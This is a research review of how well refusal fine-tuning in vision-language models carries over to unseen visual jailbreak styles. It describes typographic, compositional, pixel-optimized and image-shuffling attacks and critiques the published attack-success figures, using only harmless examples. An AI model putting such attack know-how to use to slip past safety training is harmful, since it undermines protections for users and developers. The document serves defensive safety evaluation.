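# Generalization of refusal fine-tuning in vision-language models to unseen visual jailbreak styles

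## What is refusal fine-tuning, and what is an unseen attack style?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. People use VLMs to read documents, describe photographs and answer questions about images. Developers usually train them to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input designed to make the model answer anyway. In a VLM, the jailbreak can be in the image. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses in multimodal models, 58 of which involved images or video.

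Refusal fine-tuning, the most direct remedy, is further training on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with ordinary requests and helpful answers. But a training set can only include the kinds of attack its collectors had thought of. Whether the trained model also refuses harmful requests in a visual form absent from the data has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as "absent".

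### How an image reaches the language model

Most open VLMs have three parts. An image encoder turns the pixels into vectors. A projection layer converts those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted image and the user's text together and writes an answer. In the notation of Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, with $x_I$ for the image and $e_T$ for the vectors of the text:

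$$e_I = V(x_I), \qquad e_{IT} = P(e_I), \qquad y = L(e_T, e_{IT})$$

Here $V$ is the encoder, $P$ the projection layer, $L$ the language model and $y$ the answer.

The language model in this chain normally starts as a text-only model that already refuses harmful requests. Those refusals may not carry over to images, even though text and images pass through the same $L$. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) gave an early explanation, describing the image vectors as "only semantically but not safely aligned" with the text vectors. The vector for a picture of a knife is close enough to the one for the word "knife" that the model can talk about knives, but refusal training only adjusted the model's response to vectors that came from text.

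Building a VLM usually involves training a language model further on images and questions about them, and this removes some of the model's refusals, even to requests without an image. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) sent the same text-only questions to the language model Vicuna-7B and to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a VLM built on it. The share of unsafe questions that the model did not refuse rose from 9.5% for Vicuna to 26.5% for LLaVA. The visual training data contained some harmful examples, but when the researchers removed those they could find and trained again, the share was still 22.5%. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) also reports a loss of safety even where the training data are safe.

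Adding an image can also weaken a model's refusals. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that Qwen-VL-Chat's defences against pornographic content succeeded in 70.64% of cases when the content was text, but in only 4.23% when the same content was an image. The paper's explanation is that the layers that trigger refusal do not receive the meaning of images in the same form as the meaning of text. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports a related effect, in which adding an image shifts the model's internal activations towards the region typical of safe requests. The larger this shift, the more often attacks succeed.

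Those measurements come from older models, but the gap persists in newer ones. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open VLMs of 2 to 32 billion parameters by pairing pictures with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. The models refused in 10% to 93% of cases when the pictures were harmful, depending on the model. When the harmful intent appeared as written words in the picture, the range was 62% to 100%. Refusal seems to follow the text a model can read in the image. On average, a set of 88 neurons, less than 0.01% of the total, accounted for much of the refusal of harmful text. The researchers found no comparably small set for harmful images.

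Li and colleagues concluded that refusal depends primarily on the text of the request, not the image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, dispute this. They attached a plain white picture to requests that never mention an image, which clearly changed the willingness to refuse in 17 of 22 model settings, increasing it in 10 and decreasing it in 7. The two results conflict less than this suggests, because an ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the white picture. The presence of an image mattered, but its content hardly did. Both studies therefore suggest that harmful content in an image has little effect on refusal.

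The blank-image study included two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one trained after harmful examples were removed from its data and the other trained with refusal data added. Adding a blank image lowered the first model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3%. It raised the second model's rate from 87.2% to 95.4%, and also raised that model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 56.8% to 71.9%. A single pair of models is weak evidence, but this is what one would expect if refusal fine-tuning had taught the second model to treat any attached image as a warning sign.

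Text safety training still carries over to images, though only partly and imprecisely. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) takes an internal direction associated with refusing text, found without any image data, and strengthens it while the model processes images. In most layers, this makes the models refuse unsafe inputs more often than safe ones, but they also start to refuse harmless inputs.

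### The training objective

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write safety fine-tuning as the search for model weights $\theta$ that minimize a sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The unsafe dataset $D_u$ contains harmful requests with their images. In refusal fine-tuning, the target answer to each request is a refusal. The retained dataset $D_r$ contains ordinary requests with helpful answers. The weight $\gamma \geq 0$ sets how much the ordinary data count. If $\gamma$ is zero, a model could reach a perfect score by refusing everything.

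Each loss is normally the standard one for language models. For a target answer of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

$$\ell = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, x_T, x_I)$$

where $x_T$ is the text of the request. The loss is small when the model gives each token of the target a high probability. Take a refusal of five tokens. If the model assigns each of them a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.53. If it assigns the first token only 0.1 and the other four 0.9, the loss is about 2.72, and most of that comes from the opening word. Training pushes hardest where the model is furthest from the target, which in a model inclined to comply is often the very start of the answer.

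In the version that Chakraborty and colleagues trained for comparison, the two losses had equal weight and every harmful request had the same target, "I cannot assist with this". They trained only the language model's weights and froze the encoder and the projection layer, so an image produced the same vectors before and after training.

Neither loss contains a term for harm. The total loss falls whenever the model becomes more likely to refuse the unsafe examples and to answer the ordinary ones helpfully, whatever feature of the input it relies on. Suppose every unsafe example has words drawn in the image and no ordinary example does. A model that refuses whenever it detects words in an image will then do as well on the training data as a model that understands the request. A feature that predicts refusal in the training data but has nothing to do with harm is called a shortcut.

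Developers can add safety data at two stages. In mixed fine-tuning, they add it to the images, questions and answers from which the VLM first learns to use pictures, so it learns both in one run. In post-hoc fine-tuning, they train a finished VLM a little more. Zong and colleagues tried both with VLGuard, their set of about 3,000 instruction-response pairs. The post-hoc route takes less compute and works on models built by others, but it needs some helpful examples alongside the refusals, because safety data alone can make a model refuse too much. The mixed route already includes far more ordinary data than safety data.

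### How researchers score an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge scores as successful. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, count an attempt as a success if the answer engages with the malicious request. With $I(Q)$ equal to 1 for a success and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{Q \in D} I(Q)$$

where $D$ is the set of attack attempts. An ASR of 20% means that one attempt in five succeeded.

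A model can have a low ASR without refusing. Liu and colleagues noticed that some models looked safe because they misread the picture or went off topic, so they reported the refusal rate separately. ASR also depends on how answers are judged. In their main results, Zong and colleagues counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. Checking the same answers for harmful content can give a very different ASR. The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

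### The main attack styles

An attack style is a family of jailbreaks that deliver the harmful request in the same way. The named styles don't have sharp boundaries.

In a typographic attack, the request is written inside the image, and the accompanying message is bland. A harmless example is a white image containing the words "how to bake sourdough bread", sent with a message asking the model to answer the question in the image. FigStep, by Gong and colleagues, is the standard typographic attack. In 2023 they reported an average ASR of 82.5% on six open VLMs, using 500 harmful questions on ten topics. *StructBreak* (2026) reports that typographic attacks succeed significantly less often on frontier models such as GPT-5 as text reading improves and developers deploy targeted defences.

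A second family uses images related to the request, often made with an image generator. For example, a question about baking bread might come with a generated photograph of a loaf. MM-SafetyBench is the usual test, with 1,680 questions across 13 scenarios and three images for each question, or 5,040 question-image pairs. One image is a generated picture of the question's key phrase, one shows the phrase as text, and one combines the two. Because two thirds of the images contain writing, and writing raises the ASR more than pictures do, good results on MM-SafetyBench may mainly reflect resistance to typographic attacks. For LLaVA-1.5-7B in 2023, the average ASR was 41.0% without an image, 45.4% with the generated picture and 71.5% with the written phrase.

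Compositional attacks split a request between the text and the image so that neither contains all of it. For example, the question "How do I make this?" asks for a bread recipe only when paired with a photograph of a loaf. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) introduced the best-known version in *Jailbreak in pieces*. They hid the image's half of the request by adjusting the pixels of innocent-looking images until the encoder gave them nearly the same vectors as a harmful image or phrase, which makes the attack pixel-optimized as well as compositional. They needed access only to the image encoder, and many VLMs use encoders that anyone can download.

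A pixel-optimized image is one whose pixels have been adjusted by gradient search, which repeatedly calculates which small changes bring the model closer to a chosen output. In a classic harmless example, a photograph of a panda is altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but an image classifier labels it as another animal. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) used this method to overcome refusals in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They optimized images on only 66 harmful sentences, and a single such image made a VLM comply with many instructions unrelated to those sentences. Gradient search suits images because pixel values vary almost continuously, whereas text changes one whole token at a time. A comparable search over text took roughly 12 times as much computation. *StructBreak* notes that pixel-optimized images often transfer poorly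 to other models and are sensitive to processing such as compression.

Other attacks only alter a picture. Most people can still recognize a cat in a photograph that has been cut into four tiles and rearranged. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency*, found that VLMs can also understand shuffled images but refuse less reliably when given them. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, shuffling the image raised the average scores of four models by 0.52 to 1.21 points. Masking, blurring and flipping had smaller effects. The researchers kept the highest score from three random shuffles, which by itself would raise the scores somewhat.

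In the last style, no part of the input is harmful by itself. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to practise running. The model should help if the image shows a clean walkway, but point out the danger if it shows a cliff edge. The paper's benchmark, MSSBench, has 1,960 pairs of requests and images, half of them safe, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. In the chat part, GPT-4o responded appropriately to 98.8% of the safe cases and 19.8% of the unsafe ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the eight models on the unsafe cases, reached 43.5%. The users in these cases need not be attacking the model, but the cases test whether it can work out what text and image mean together, and compositional attacks exploit failures to do this.

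New attack styles keep appearing. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) added four, including picture codes and visual riddles, and tested them on six frontier models. The picture code got Claude Haiku 4.5 to comply with 40.9% of the harmful requests, counting the best of five attempts, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent code in plain text.

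### A ladder of novelty

An unseen attack style is one with no examples in the safety training data. Papers often call a test "unseen" or "out of distribution" when it is new in some weaker sense. Tests can be ordered from least to most novel.

| What is new in the test | What can stay the same as in training |
|---|---|
| Examples: different wording, font or colour | Attack style, harm categories, source of the data |
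| Harm category: fraud in training, privacy in the test | Attack style, source of the data |
| Dataset: other authors, questions and images | Attack style, and often the harm categories |
| Attack style: writing in training, photographs in the test | Harm categories, and a fixed set of test images |
| Attacker: someone adapts the attack to the trained model | Nothing that the defender can count on |

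*SelfGuard* (2026) carefully tests the smallest kind of style change by varying the font, size and colour of FigStep images and covering parts of them. As a control, it puts harmless questions into the same kind of images, because otherwise a system that flagged all writing would get a perfect score. The paper tests a detector that screens inputs, so the results don't show how well refusal fine-tuning generalizes, but the same design would work well for testing that.

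The right-hand column shows why success on one rung does not establish success on the next. A model can rely on a shortcut based on anything that stays the same between training and test. For example, a model that has learned to refuse any picture with black writing on a white background will pass tests with new typographic examples, a new harm category, or another typographic dataset. Its ASR could be close to zero in all of these tests even though it had learned nothing about harm. The protection would disappear if a photograph replaced the writing.

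A new dataset does not always test a new attack style. A model trained on FigStep, for example, has in a sense already seen most of MM-SafetyBench, because the styles are similar. Chakraborty and colleagues mark which datasets a model saw during training, which many papers do not, but those marks do not show whether the attack style was new. Even when the style is new, a low ASR is not enough to show that refusal generalizes, since the model may have failed to understand the picture. A convincing test would also show that the model can answer harmless questions in the same format.

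The top level differs from the others because the attacker adapts to the defended model. How far the attacker can adapt depends on their access. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds: a white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge such as the architecture, and a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Qi and colleagues' main attack was white-box. Researchers who test a fine-tuned model on images optimized against another model are using a fixed set of attacks. To test it against an adaptive attacker, they can run the optimization again on the fine-tuned weights. A model can do very well on the fixed set and still do poorly against the adaptive attacker, so the first test can't replace the second.

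Outsiders cannot establish which attack styles a leading closed model has never seen, because developers do not publish their full safety training data. When typographic attacks stop working on a new model, it may have learned to recognize harm in any visual form, or its developers may have trained it on thousands of pictures much like FigStep's, and the refusals would look the same in either case. Inventing a style, as Azulay and colleagues did, makes novelty more plausible, but the training data may already have included something similar, and once a style is public, any developer can add it to the next round of training. Controlled evidence therefore has to come mainly from open models, where researchers add the safety data themselves and know what it contains.

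## Does ordinary safety data protect against typographic images?

Ordinary safety data seemed to protect against typographic images in 2024. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned open VLMs on VLGuard, which contains no FigStep images, and FigStep then almost completely stopped working on them. This was the strongest early evidence that refusal fine-tuning generalizes to a new kind of visual attack, but it is weaker than it looks because harmful writing in images probably wasn't new to the models.

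### What VLGuard contains

The 2,000 training images come from five existing collections: 900 Flickr photographs from a dataset about privacy, 500 images from Hateful Memes, 100 political memes, 300 pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes, and 200 clickbait or deceptive advertisements. The researchers showed each image to OpenAI's GPT-4V and asked whether it was harmful. For a harmful image, GPT-4V wrote one instruction about it and a refusal that explained the problem. For a harmless image, it wrote an ordinary question with a helpful answer and a harmful request with a refusal.

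Each of the 2,000 images therefore has exactly one refusal, and about half also have a helpful answer, so 2,000 of the roughly 3,000 pairs are refusals. The paper's main text lists 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless images, while an appendix table reverses these counts, but the total is about 3,000 pairs either way.

Each harmless picture in the data appears once with a helpful answer and once with a refusal, so the model has to use the text of the request to tell which is right. Harmful pictures, which make up the other half of the data, appear only with refusals, so a model can learn to refuse based on the picture alone.

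For post-hoc fine-tuning, the researchers combined VLGuard with 5,000 ordinary examples from each model's original training data. Training all the weights of LLaVA-1.5-7B this way took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. In mixed fine-tuning, VLGuard made up 0.3% of the data for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.1% for MiniGPT-v2, another open VLM.

Adding the 5,000 ordinary examples greatly reduced over-refusal. The researchers measured this with XSTest, a set of text questions that includes 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of the harmless questions. After training on VLGuard alone it answered 41.6%, and with the ordinary examples added it answered 80.8%. The ordinary examples also raised the share of XSTest's harmful questions that the model failed to refuse, but only from 0% to 6.0%. VLGuard's own 1,000 helpful answers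 had not prevented over-refusal, perhaps because they are all about images and XSTest has none. Using 5,000 text-only examples from an unrelated dataset worked about as well as using LLaVA's own data.

### The FigStep results

Before safety training, FigStep had an attack success rate (ASR) of 90.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 92.9% on the 13B version. Afterwards it was 0% on both, whether the fine-tuning was post-hoc or mixed and whether the researchers updated all the weights or only a small added set. On MiniGPT-v2, the ASR fell from 93.6% to 2.0% with post-hoc fine-tuning and to 0% with mixed fine-tuning.

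These figures come from searching the answers for refusal phrases. The researchers also scored the answers with Llama-Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The LLaVA models stayed at 0%, and MiniGPT-v2 had 1.5% and 0%. An ASR of zero on the first measure means that every answer contained a refusal phrase, so these models were refusing rather than simply failing to read the images.

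The fine-tuned models also did not refuse every image. In a blind comparison of answers to harmless questions about harmless test images, three people preferred the post-hoc fine-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5-7B to the original 55% of the time. But the comparison used only 30 questions, with images from the same collections as the training set, and later tests found that some VLGuard-trained models refused harmless images much more often.

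Removing the harmful examples from LLaVA's ordinary training data, without adding any refusals, gave much weaker protection. FigStep's attack success rate, measured with Llama-Guard, fell from 88.8% to 72.6% for the 7B model and from 88.1% to 73.3% for the 13B model.

FigStep's zero success rates look a little suspicious next to the results for a simple text attack, in which the user asks the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the text attack worked 78.3% of the time before post-hoc training and 13.1% afterwards. Resistance to it grew as the researchers increased the safety data from 100 to 2,000 examples, whereas even a small number of examples did much to stop plain harmful requests. If the model had mainly learned to recognize harm, it is odd that FigStep failed completely while the text attack still sometimes worked. One possible reason is that FigStep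 images gave the model an easy visual cue for refusing.

### How new were the tests?

VLGuard's own test set is the least novel kind of test, because only the individual examples are new. Its 1,000 images come from the same five collections as the training images, and GPT-4V wrote the requests in the same way. Post-hoc training worked very well on this set. The share of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse fell from 72.6% to 0.2% for requests about harmful images, and from 87.5% to 0.9% for harmful requests about harmless images.

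To test whether refusals extend to a new harm category, the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on two samples of 500 VLGuard images, each with the 5,000 ordinary examples. One sample was random and the other left out everything related to privacy. The model trained without privacy examples still had an ASR of zero on the harmful privacy images in the test set. The personal-data category has only 69 test images, so this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. The bigger limitation is that every harmful image in this test calls for a refusal, and the images and requests look like those in training. The experiment is good evidence that refusals carry over from one topic to another within a dataset, but it does not test a new attack style.

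FigStep is a new dataset, so it is at least on the third rung. Whether it is also a new attack style depends on what the training images looked like. Memes and advertisements make up 800 of the 2,000 images (40%), and such images usually contain text. In a hateful meme, much of the harm is often in the words. One training example in the paper, for which the target answer is a refusal, asks the model to follow the medical advice "mentioned in the image", which only makes sense if the image contains written advice.

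So the models had very probably been trained to refuse pictures containing harmful text. They had probably not been trained on FigStep's layout, in which the image contains only text and that text is the request. I would place the result between the third and fourth rungs, since it shows that refusals carry over from memes and advertisements to plain images of text. That is useful, but it is a shorter step than from photographs to text.

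The training data may still have discouraged the crude shortcut of refusing any image with writing. Hateful Memes supplied 500 images, but only 260 of the harmful examples are categorized as discrimination. GPT-4V may have put some of the other memes in different harm categories, but it probably judged many of them harmless, and those would also have had helpful answers. However, if no training image consisted of plain text on a blank background, the model could still have learned to refuse all such images, because it saw no helpful answers to them.

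A variant of the privacy experiment could test this. It would remove memes, advertisements and any other images with writing from the training data, retrain the model, and evaluate it on FigStep and on harmless questions in the same layout. If the model still refused the harmful questions and answered the harmless ones, typographic attacks would be a real example of an unseen style that refusal fine-tuning had covered. The zeros on FigStep aren't enough to show this, because all 500 of its questions are harmful, so a model that refused everything in that layout would also score zero. FigStep's images are also fixed. When the researchers optimized images against the fine-tuned weights, the models became more harmful again, though they remained safer than the originals.

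### Does text-only refusal training carry over?

Text-only safety data gives a cleaner test because it contains no writing in images. If a model trained on it resists FigStep, that resistance can't come from seeing typographic attacks in the safety data.

Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on an existing text-only safety dataset and the same 5,000 ordinary examples as before. The model stopped complying with plain harmful text instructions, and the agreeable-phrase trick succeeded 8.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% after VLGuard training. But FigStep's ASR fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%. On VLGuard's test set, the failure rate fell only from 87.5% to 85.1% for harmful requests about harmless images, and from 72.6% to 56.6% for harmful images. The researchers concluded that text-only data is not enough for VLMs.

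*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result on the larger LLaVA model. Fine-tuning on 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless text requests reduced FigStep's ASR from 50.0% to 3.6%. On InternVL2.5-8B, a newer open VLM, the same kind of data reduced it only from 38.8% to 30.6%. The table also includes Qwen2-VL-7B and MiMo-VL-7B-RL, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

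| Model | Study | FigStep ASR before | After text-only training | After VLGuard training (post-hoc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Zong and colleagues | 90.4% | 87.0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Ding and colleagues | 50.0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Ding and colleagues | 58.53% (probably an error) | 18.8% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Ding and colleagues | 38.8% | 30.6% | 0% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | Ding and colleagues | 11.0% | 8.6% | 5.4% |

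The Qwen2-VL baseline of 58.53% looks like a copying mistake. The same number appears in the same row of the paper as the model's score on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, where 878 correct answers out of 1,500 would give exactly that score. FigStep has 500 images, so its ASR should be a multiple of 0.2, and 58.53 isn't. The FigStep check is not decisive, since Zong and colleagues' 92.9% for LLaVA-1.5-13B fails it too, but the repeated number is hard to explain otherwise. The 18.8% after training may well be right, but without a reliable baseline we can't tell how much the training helped.

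That leaves one large gain and three small ones. The studies differ in several ways, most interestingly in their data. Ding and colleagues attached a plain black image to every text example, harmful or harmless, so their models learned to refuse harmful text while an image was present. In the earlier study, by Zong and colleagues, the refusals came from text-only data, while the ordinary examples came from LLaVA's training set, which consists mostly of questions about images. A model could fit this data by refusing harmful text when there was no image and being helpful whenever there was one. This would explain why Zong and colleagues saw strong protection on text and almost none on FigStep. Repeating their experiment with a blank image attached to each refusal would test this explanation.

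Text-only training eliminated 93% of the successful FigStep attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B, but only about 21% on InternVL2.5-8B and 22% on MiMo-VL. The black images can't fully explain this difference, because all three models had them. A better ability to read images doesn't explain it in any simple way either, since InternVL2.5-8B scored 62.9% on MMStar and LLaVA-1.5-13B only 34.1%. Perhaps the newer models had already learned to refuse the easier FigStep questions, leaving only the harder ones, but this is a guess because their developers' training data are not available. The training also differed between models, as the researchers added written reasoning to the examples for MiMo-VL.

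The measured ASR also depends on the judge. Before any safety training, LLaVA-1.5-13B had a FigStep ASR of 92.9% when Zong and colleagues looked for refusal phrases and 88.1% when they used Llama-Guard. Ding and colleagues used a later version of Llama-Guard and got 50.0% for what should be the same model and the same 500 questions. The later classifier may be more lenient, or the two groups may have run the model differently. In either case, Zong and colleagues' 87.0% isn't directly comparable with Ding and colleagues' 3.6%. The 87.0% also counts every answer without a refusal phrase, even if it was harmless, and the Llama-Guard check did not cover the text-trained model. But a change of judge can't explain why the gains differ so much within Ding and colleagues' own results.

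The gain on LLaVA-1.5-13B does not seem to come from refusing images in general. On the harmless half of MSSBench's chat cases, the text-trained model responded appropriately 98.3% of the time, compared with 99.7% before safety training. Those cases use ordinary scenes, so they don't rule out a tendency to refuse images of text, but nothing in the safety data would have taught the model to do that. The gain is therefore better evidence of generalization to an unseen attack style than VLGuard's ASR of zero, even though the remaining ASR is higher.

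How well text-only training carries over also depends on the attack. On InternVL2.5-8B, it did little against FigStep but reduced the ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 15.6% to 2.5%. Both tests put harmful words in an image, since the MM-SafetyBench test used that benchmark's combined images. However, MM-SafetyBench moves only the key phrase into the image and leaves the rest of the question in the text, while FigStep leaves almost nothing in the text that a text-trained refusal could respond to. This may be why the results differ so much, although the two benchmarks also use different questions.

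When neither the text nor the image is harmful by itself, text-only training did not help. On the unsafe half of MSSBench, the share of appropriate responses rose from 2.7% to 3.3% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but fell from 3.0% to 1.0% for InternVL2.5-8B and from 19.7% to 16.7% for MiMo-VL.

VLGuard training protected every model against FigStep better than text-only training did, but Ding and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images, because they updated both the language model and the projection layer with VLGuard but only the language model with text-only data. On MiMo-VL, FigStep still had an attack success rate of 5.4% after VLGuard training, so the complete protection that Zong and colleagues found in 2024 did not extend to every later model.

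Typographic images are no longer a reliably stronger attack than plain text. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recent models and found that harmful instructions succeeded 40.6% of the time as images and 50.7% as text. Averaged over both forms, success rates ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V.

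## Does training on one attack style protect against others?

In a 2024 experiment, training VLMs to refuse typographic attacks gave them little protection against compositional attacks, while training on a more varied set of attacks stopped most compositional ones. This suggests that varied data help refusal training generalize, but the two training sets differed in much more than variety, and the model trained on typographic attacks did not reliably refuse even those.

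### The experiment

Chakraborty and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, open VLMs built on the language models Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained one copy of each to refuse FigStep's typographic images and another to refuse prompts from JailBreakV, a larger collection of attacks. For ordinary data, every copy received questions from VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about photographs, with the original model's own answers as targets. The harmful data were therefore the only planned difference between the copies. (The paper also tested unlearning, which pushes a model away from harmful outputs.)

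The researchers then tested the models on Jailbreak in Pieces, the compositional attack by Shayegani and colleagues. It pairs a generic request, such as how to make the things in the picture, with an image optimized so that its encoder vector matches that of a chosen target. The target was a harmful phrase, a picture of written words, a picture of a harmful object, or a picture of both the object and words. The original attack set had eight images and two generic requests for each of eight prohibited scenarios.

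The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on this test, scored by Llama Guard and by a search for refusal phrases.

| Harmful training data | LLaVA-1.5, Llama Guard | LLaVA-1.5, refusal phrases | LLaVA-1.6, Llama Guard | LLaVA-1.6, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.69% | 90.97% | 54.86% | 68.06% |
| FigStep | 61.11% | 89.58% | 53.31% | 64.44% |
| JailBreakV | 7.86% | 8.33% | 4.85% | 7.45% |

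The two models start from different rates, so it helps to compare relative reductions. If $A_0$ is the ASR before safety training and $A_1$ the ASR afterwards, the relative reduction is

$$r = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}$$

For LLaVA-1.5 and Llama Guard, FigStep training reduces the attack success rate by $(75.69 - 61.11)/75.69$, or about 19%, and JailBreakV training reduces it by $(75.69 - 7.86)/75.69$, or about 90%. These are net reductions, since training can also make a few attacks succeed that failed before.

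Like ASR, the relative reduction depends on the judge. When ASR is measured by refusal phrases, FigStep training reduced it by only 1.5% on LLaVA-1.5. Most of the percentages for this model fit a test of 144 prompts. If the test had that many, the number of answers without a refusal phrase fell from 131 to 129. On LLaVA-1.6, FigStep training reduced ASR by about 3% when measured by Llama Guard and 5% when measured by refusal phrases. JailBreakV training reduced ASR by 89% to 91% on both models with both judges, so its advantage doesn't depend on which automatic judge is used.

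Human judges saw a smaller difference. Three volunteers scored answers from LLaVA-1.5 without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They put the ASR at 92.00% before training, 32.69% after FigStep training and 19.2% after JailBreakV training, relative reductions of 64% and 79%. But each volunteer scored only 252 answers, or about 17 for each of the 15 combinations of model and test set in the results table, so the gap between the two trained models amounts to roughly two answers.

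Even if the human scores are right, they aren't good evidence that refusals generalized. About nine in ten of the FigStep-trained model's answers contained no refusal phrase. If only a third were harmful, the model must often have given a harmless answer without refusing, for example by going off topic.

### Did the FigStep-trained model learn to refuse FigStep?

In the same human scores, FigStep training reduced LLaVA-1.5's ASR on FigStep itself only from 53.84% to 30.76%, even though the model had already seen the test images paired with refusals. The researchers had not split FigStep into training and test images because it is small. JailBreakV training reduced the ASR on FigStep further, to 16.53%.

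FigStep images should have been the easiest for the FigStep-trained model to refuse. In experiments by Zong and colleagues, VLGuard training, which contains no FigStep images, reduced FigStep's ASR to zero on the same base model. The human sample is small, but about five harmful answers in 17 would be unlikely if the true rate were near zero. The FigStep-trained model had not properly learned typographic refusal, so its results provide little evidence about whether typographic training transfers.

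It isn't clear why the training worked so poorly. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that forcing a model towards a fixed refusal makes it memorize the training prompts instead of generalizing. That could explain failures on new prompts, but not failures on the training images. Too little training doesn't obviously explain the result either, because the two versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained for similar times (13.68 hours on FigStep and 14.26 hours on JailBreakV), and the JailBreakV-trained model learned to refuse well.

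### What else differed between the training sets?

Even setting aside the FigStep-trained model's failure to learn, the comparison does not show that a greater variety of attack styles helped, because the datasets also differ in size. FigStep has 500 prompts and JailBreakV has 28,000. The similar training times suggest that both models processed a similar number of examples, so the FigStep-trained model probably saw each image much more often. A fair comparison would use 500 prompts from each set or enlarge FigStep to match.

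The harms differ too. FigStep's questions cover ten topics, while JailBreakV has 2,000 underlying questions under 16 safety policies. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an average similarity between questions of 0.20 for FigStep and 0.12 for its own set, where lower means more varied. A model trained on JailBreakV may do better on Jailbreak in Pieces because it has seen more kinds of harm, regardless of the visual form.

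JailBreakV uses five attack methods, but only FigStep and the question-related images of MM-SafetyBench are visual. The other three are text jailbreaks, which rewrite or surround the request with wording that has worked against language models. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the attack samples as coming from eight sources, but these are sources of harmful questions, such as earlier datasets and questions written by GPT, not different attack styles.

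Text jailbreaks make up 20,000 of the 28,000 prompts, or 71%. Luo and colleagues paired each of 5,000 text jailbreaks with a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated picture. The choice of image made little difference to the ASR on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which stayed between 59.9% and 63.2%. If Chakraborty and colleagues' training sample had a similar mix, the model mostly learned to refuse harmful text paired with an irrelevant picture. That alone may give considerable protection, as Ding and colleagues' text-only training with black images did for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

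JailBreakV also overlaps somewhat with the test. Its 8,000 visual prompts consist of FigStep images and three kinds of MM-SafetyBench images, in equal shares. The MM-SafetyBench prompts with writing in the image split the question between image and text, which is already close to a compositional attack. Jailbreak in Pieces still differs because its images are optimized and its text is more generic, but JailBreakV, unlike FigStep alone, trains a model to refuse requests that are split between text and image.

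FigStep also overlaps with the test because some of the images in Jailbreak in Pieces resemble pictures of written words to the encoder. If the FigStep-trained model had learned to refuse harmful writing, it might have resisted those images better than the ones that imitate objects. Separate results for the four kinds of target could show whether it did, but Chakraborty and colleagues report only the combined rate.

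The ordinary data allow one more explanation. VQA-v2 consists mostly of short factual questions, such as what colour something is. It gives a model little practice in explaining how to make an object in a photograph, which many of the compositional test prompts ask for. A model could learn to answer short questions and refuse requests for instructions. It would then keep its accuracy on VQA-v2, as the JailBreakV-trained LLaVA-1.5 did (68.45%, compared with 68.17% originally), and still score very well on Jailbreak in Pieces. Asking the same generic questions about harmless objects, such as a loaf of bread or a chair, would test this.

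### Why miniJailBreakV is not a held-out style

The researchers also tested every model on miniJailBreakV, a small subset of JailBreakV. Training on JailBreakV greatly reduced attack success there. On LLaVA-1.5, the ASR measured by Llama Guard fell from 37.5% to 6.79%, and the ASR based on refusal phrases fell from 66.43% to zero. On LLaVA-1.6, the two rates fell from 40.72% to 5.28% and from 64.64% to zero.

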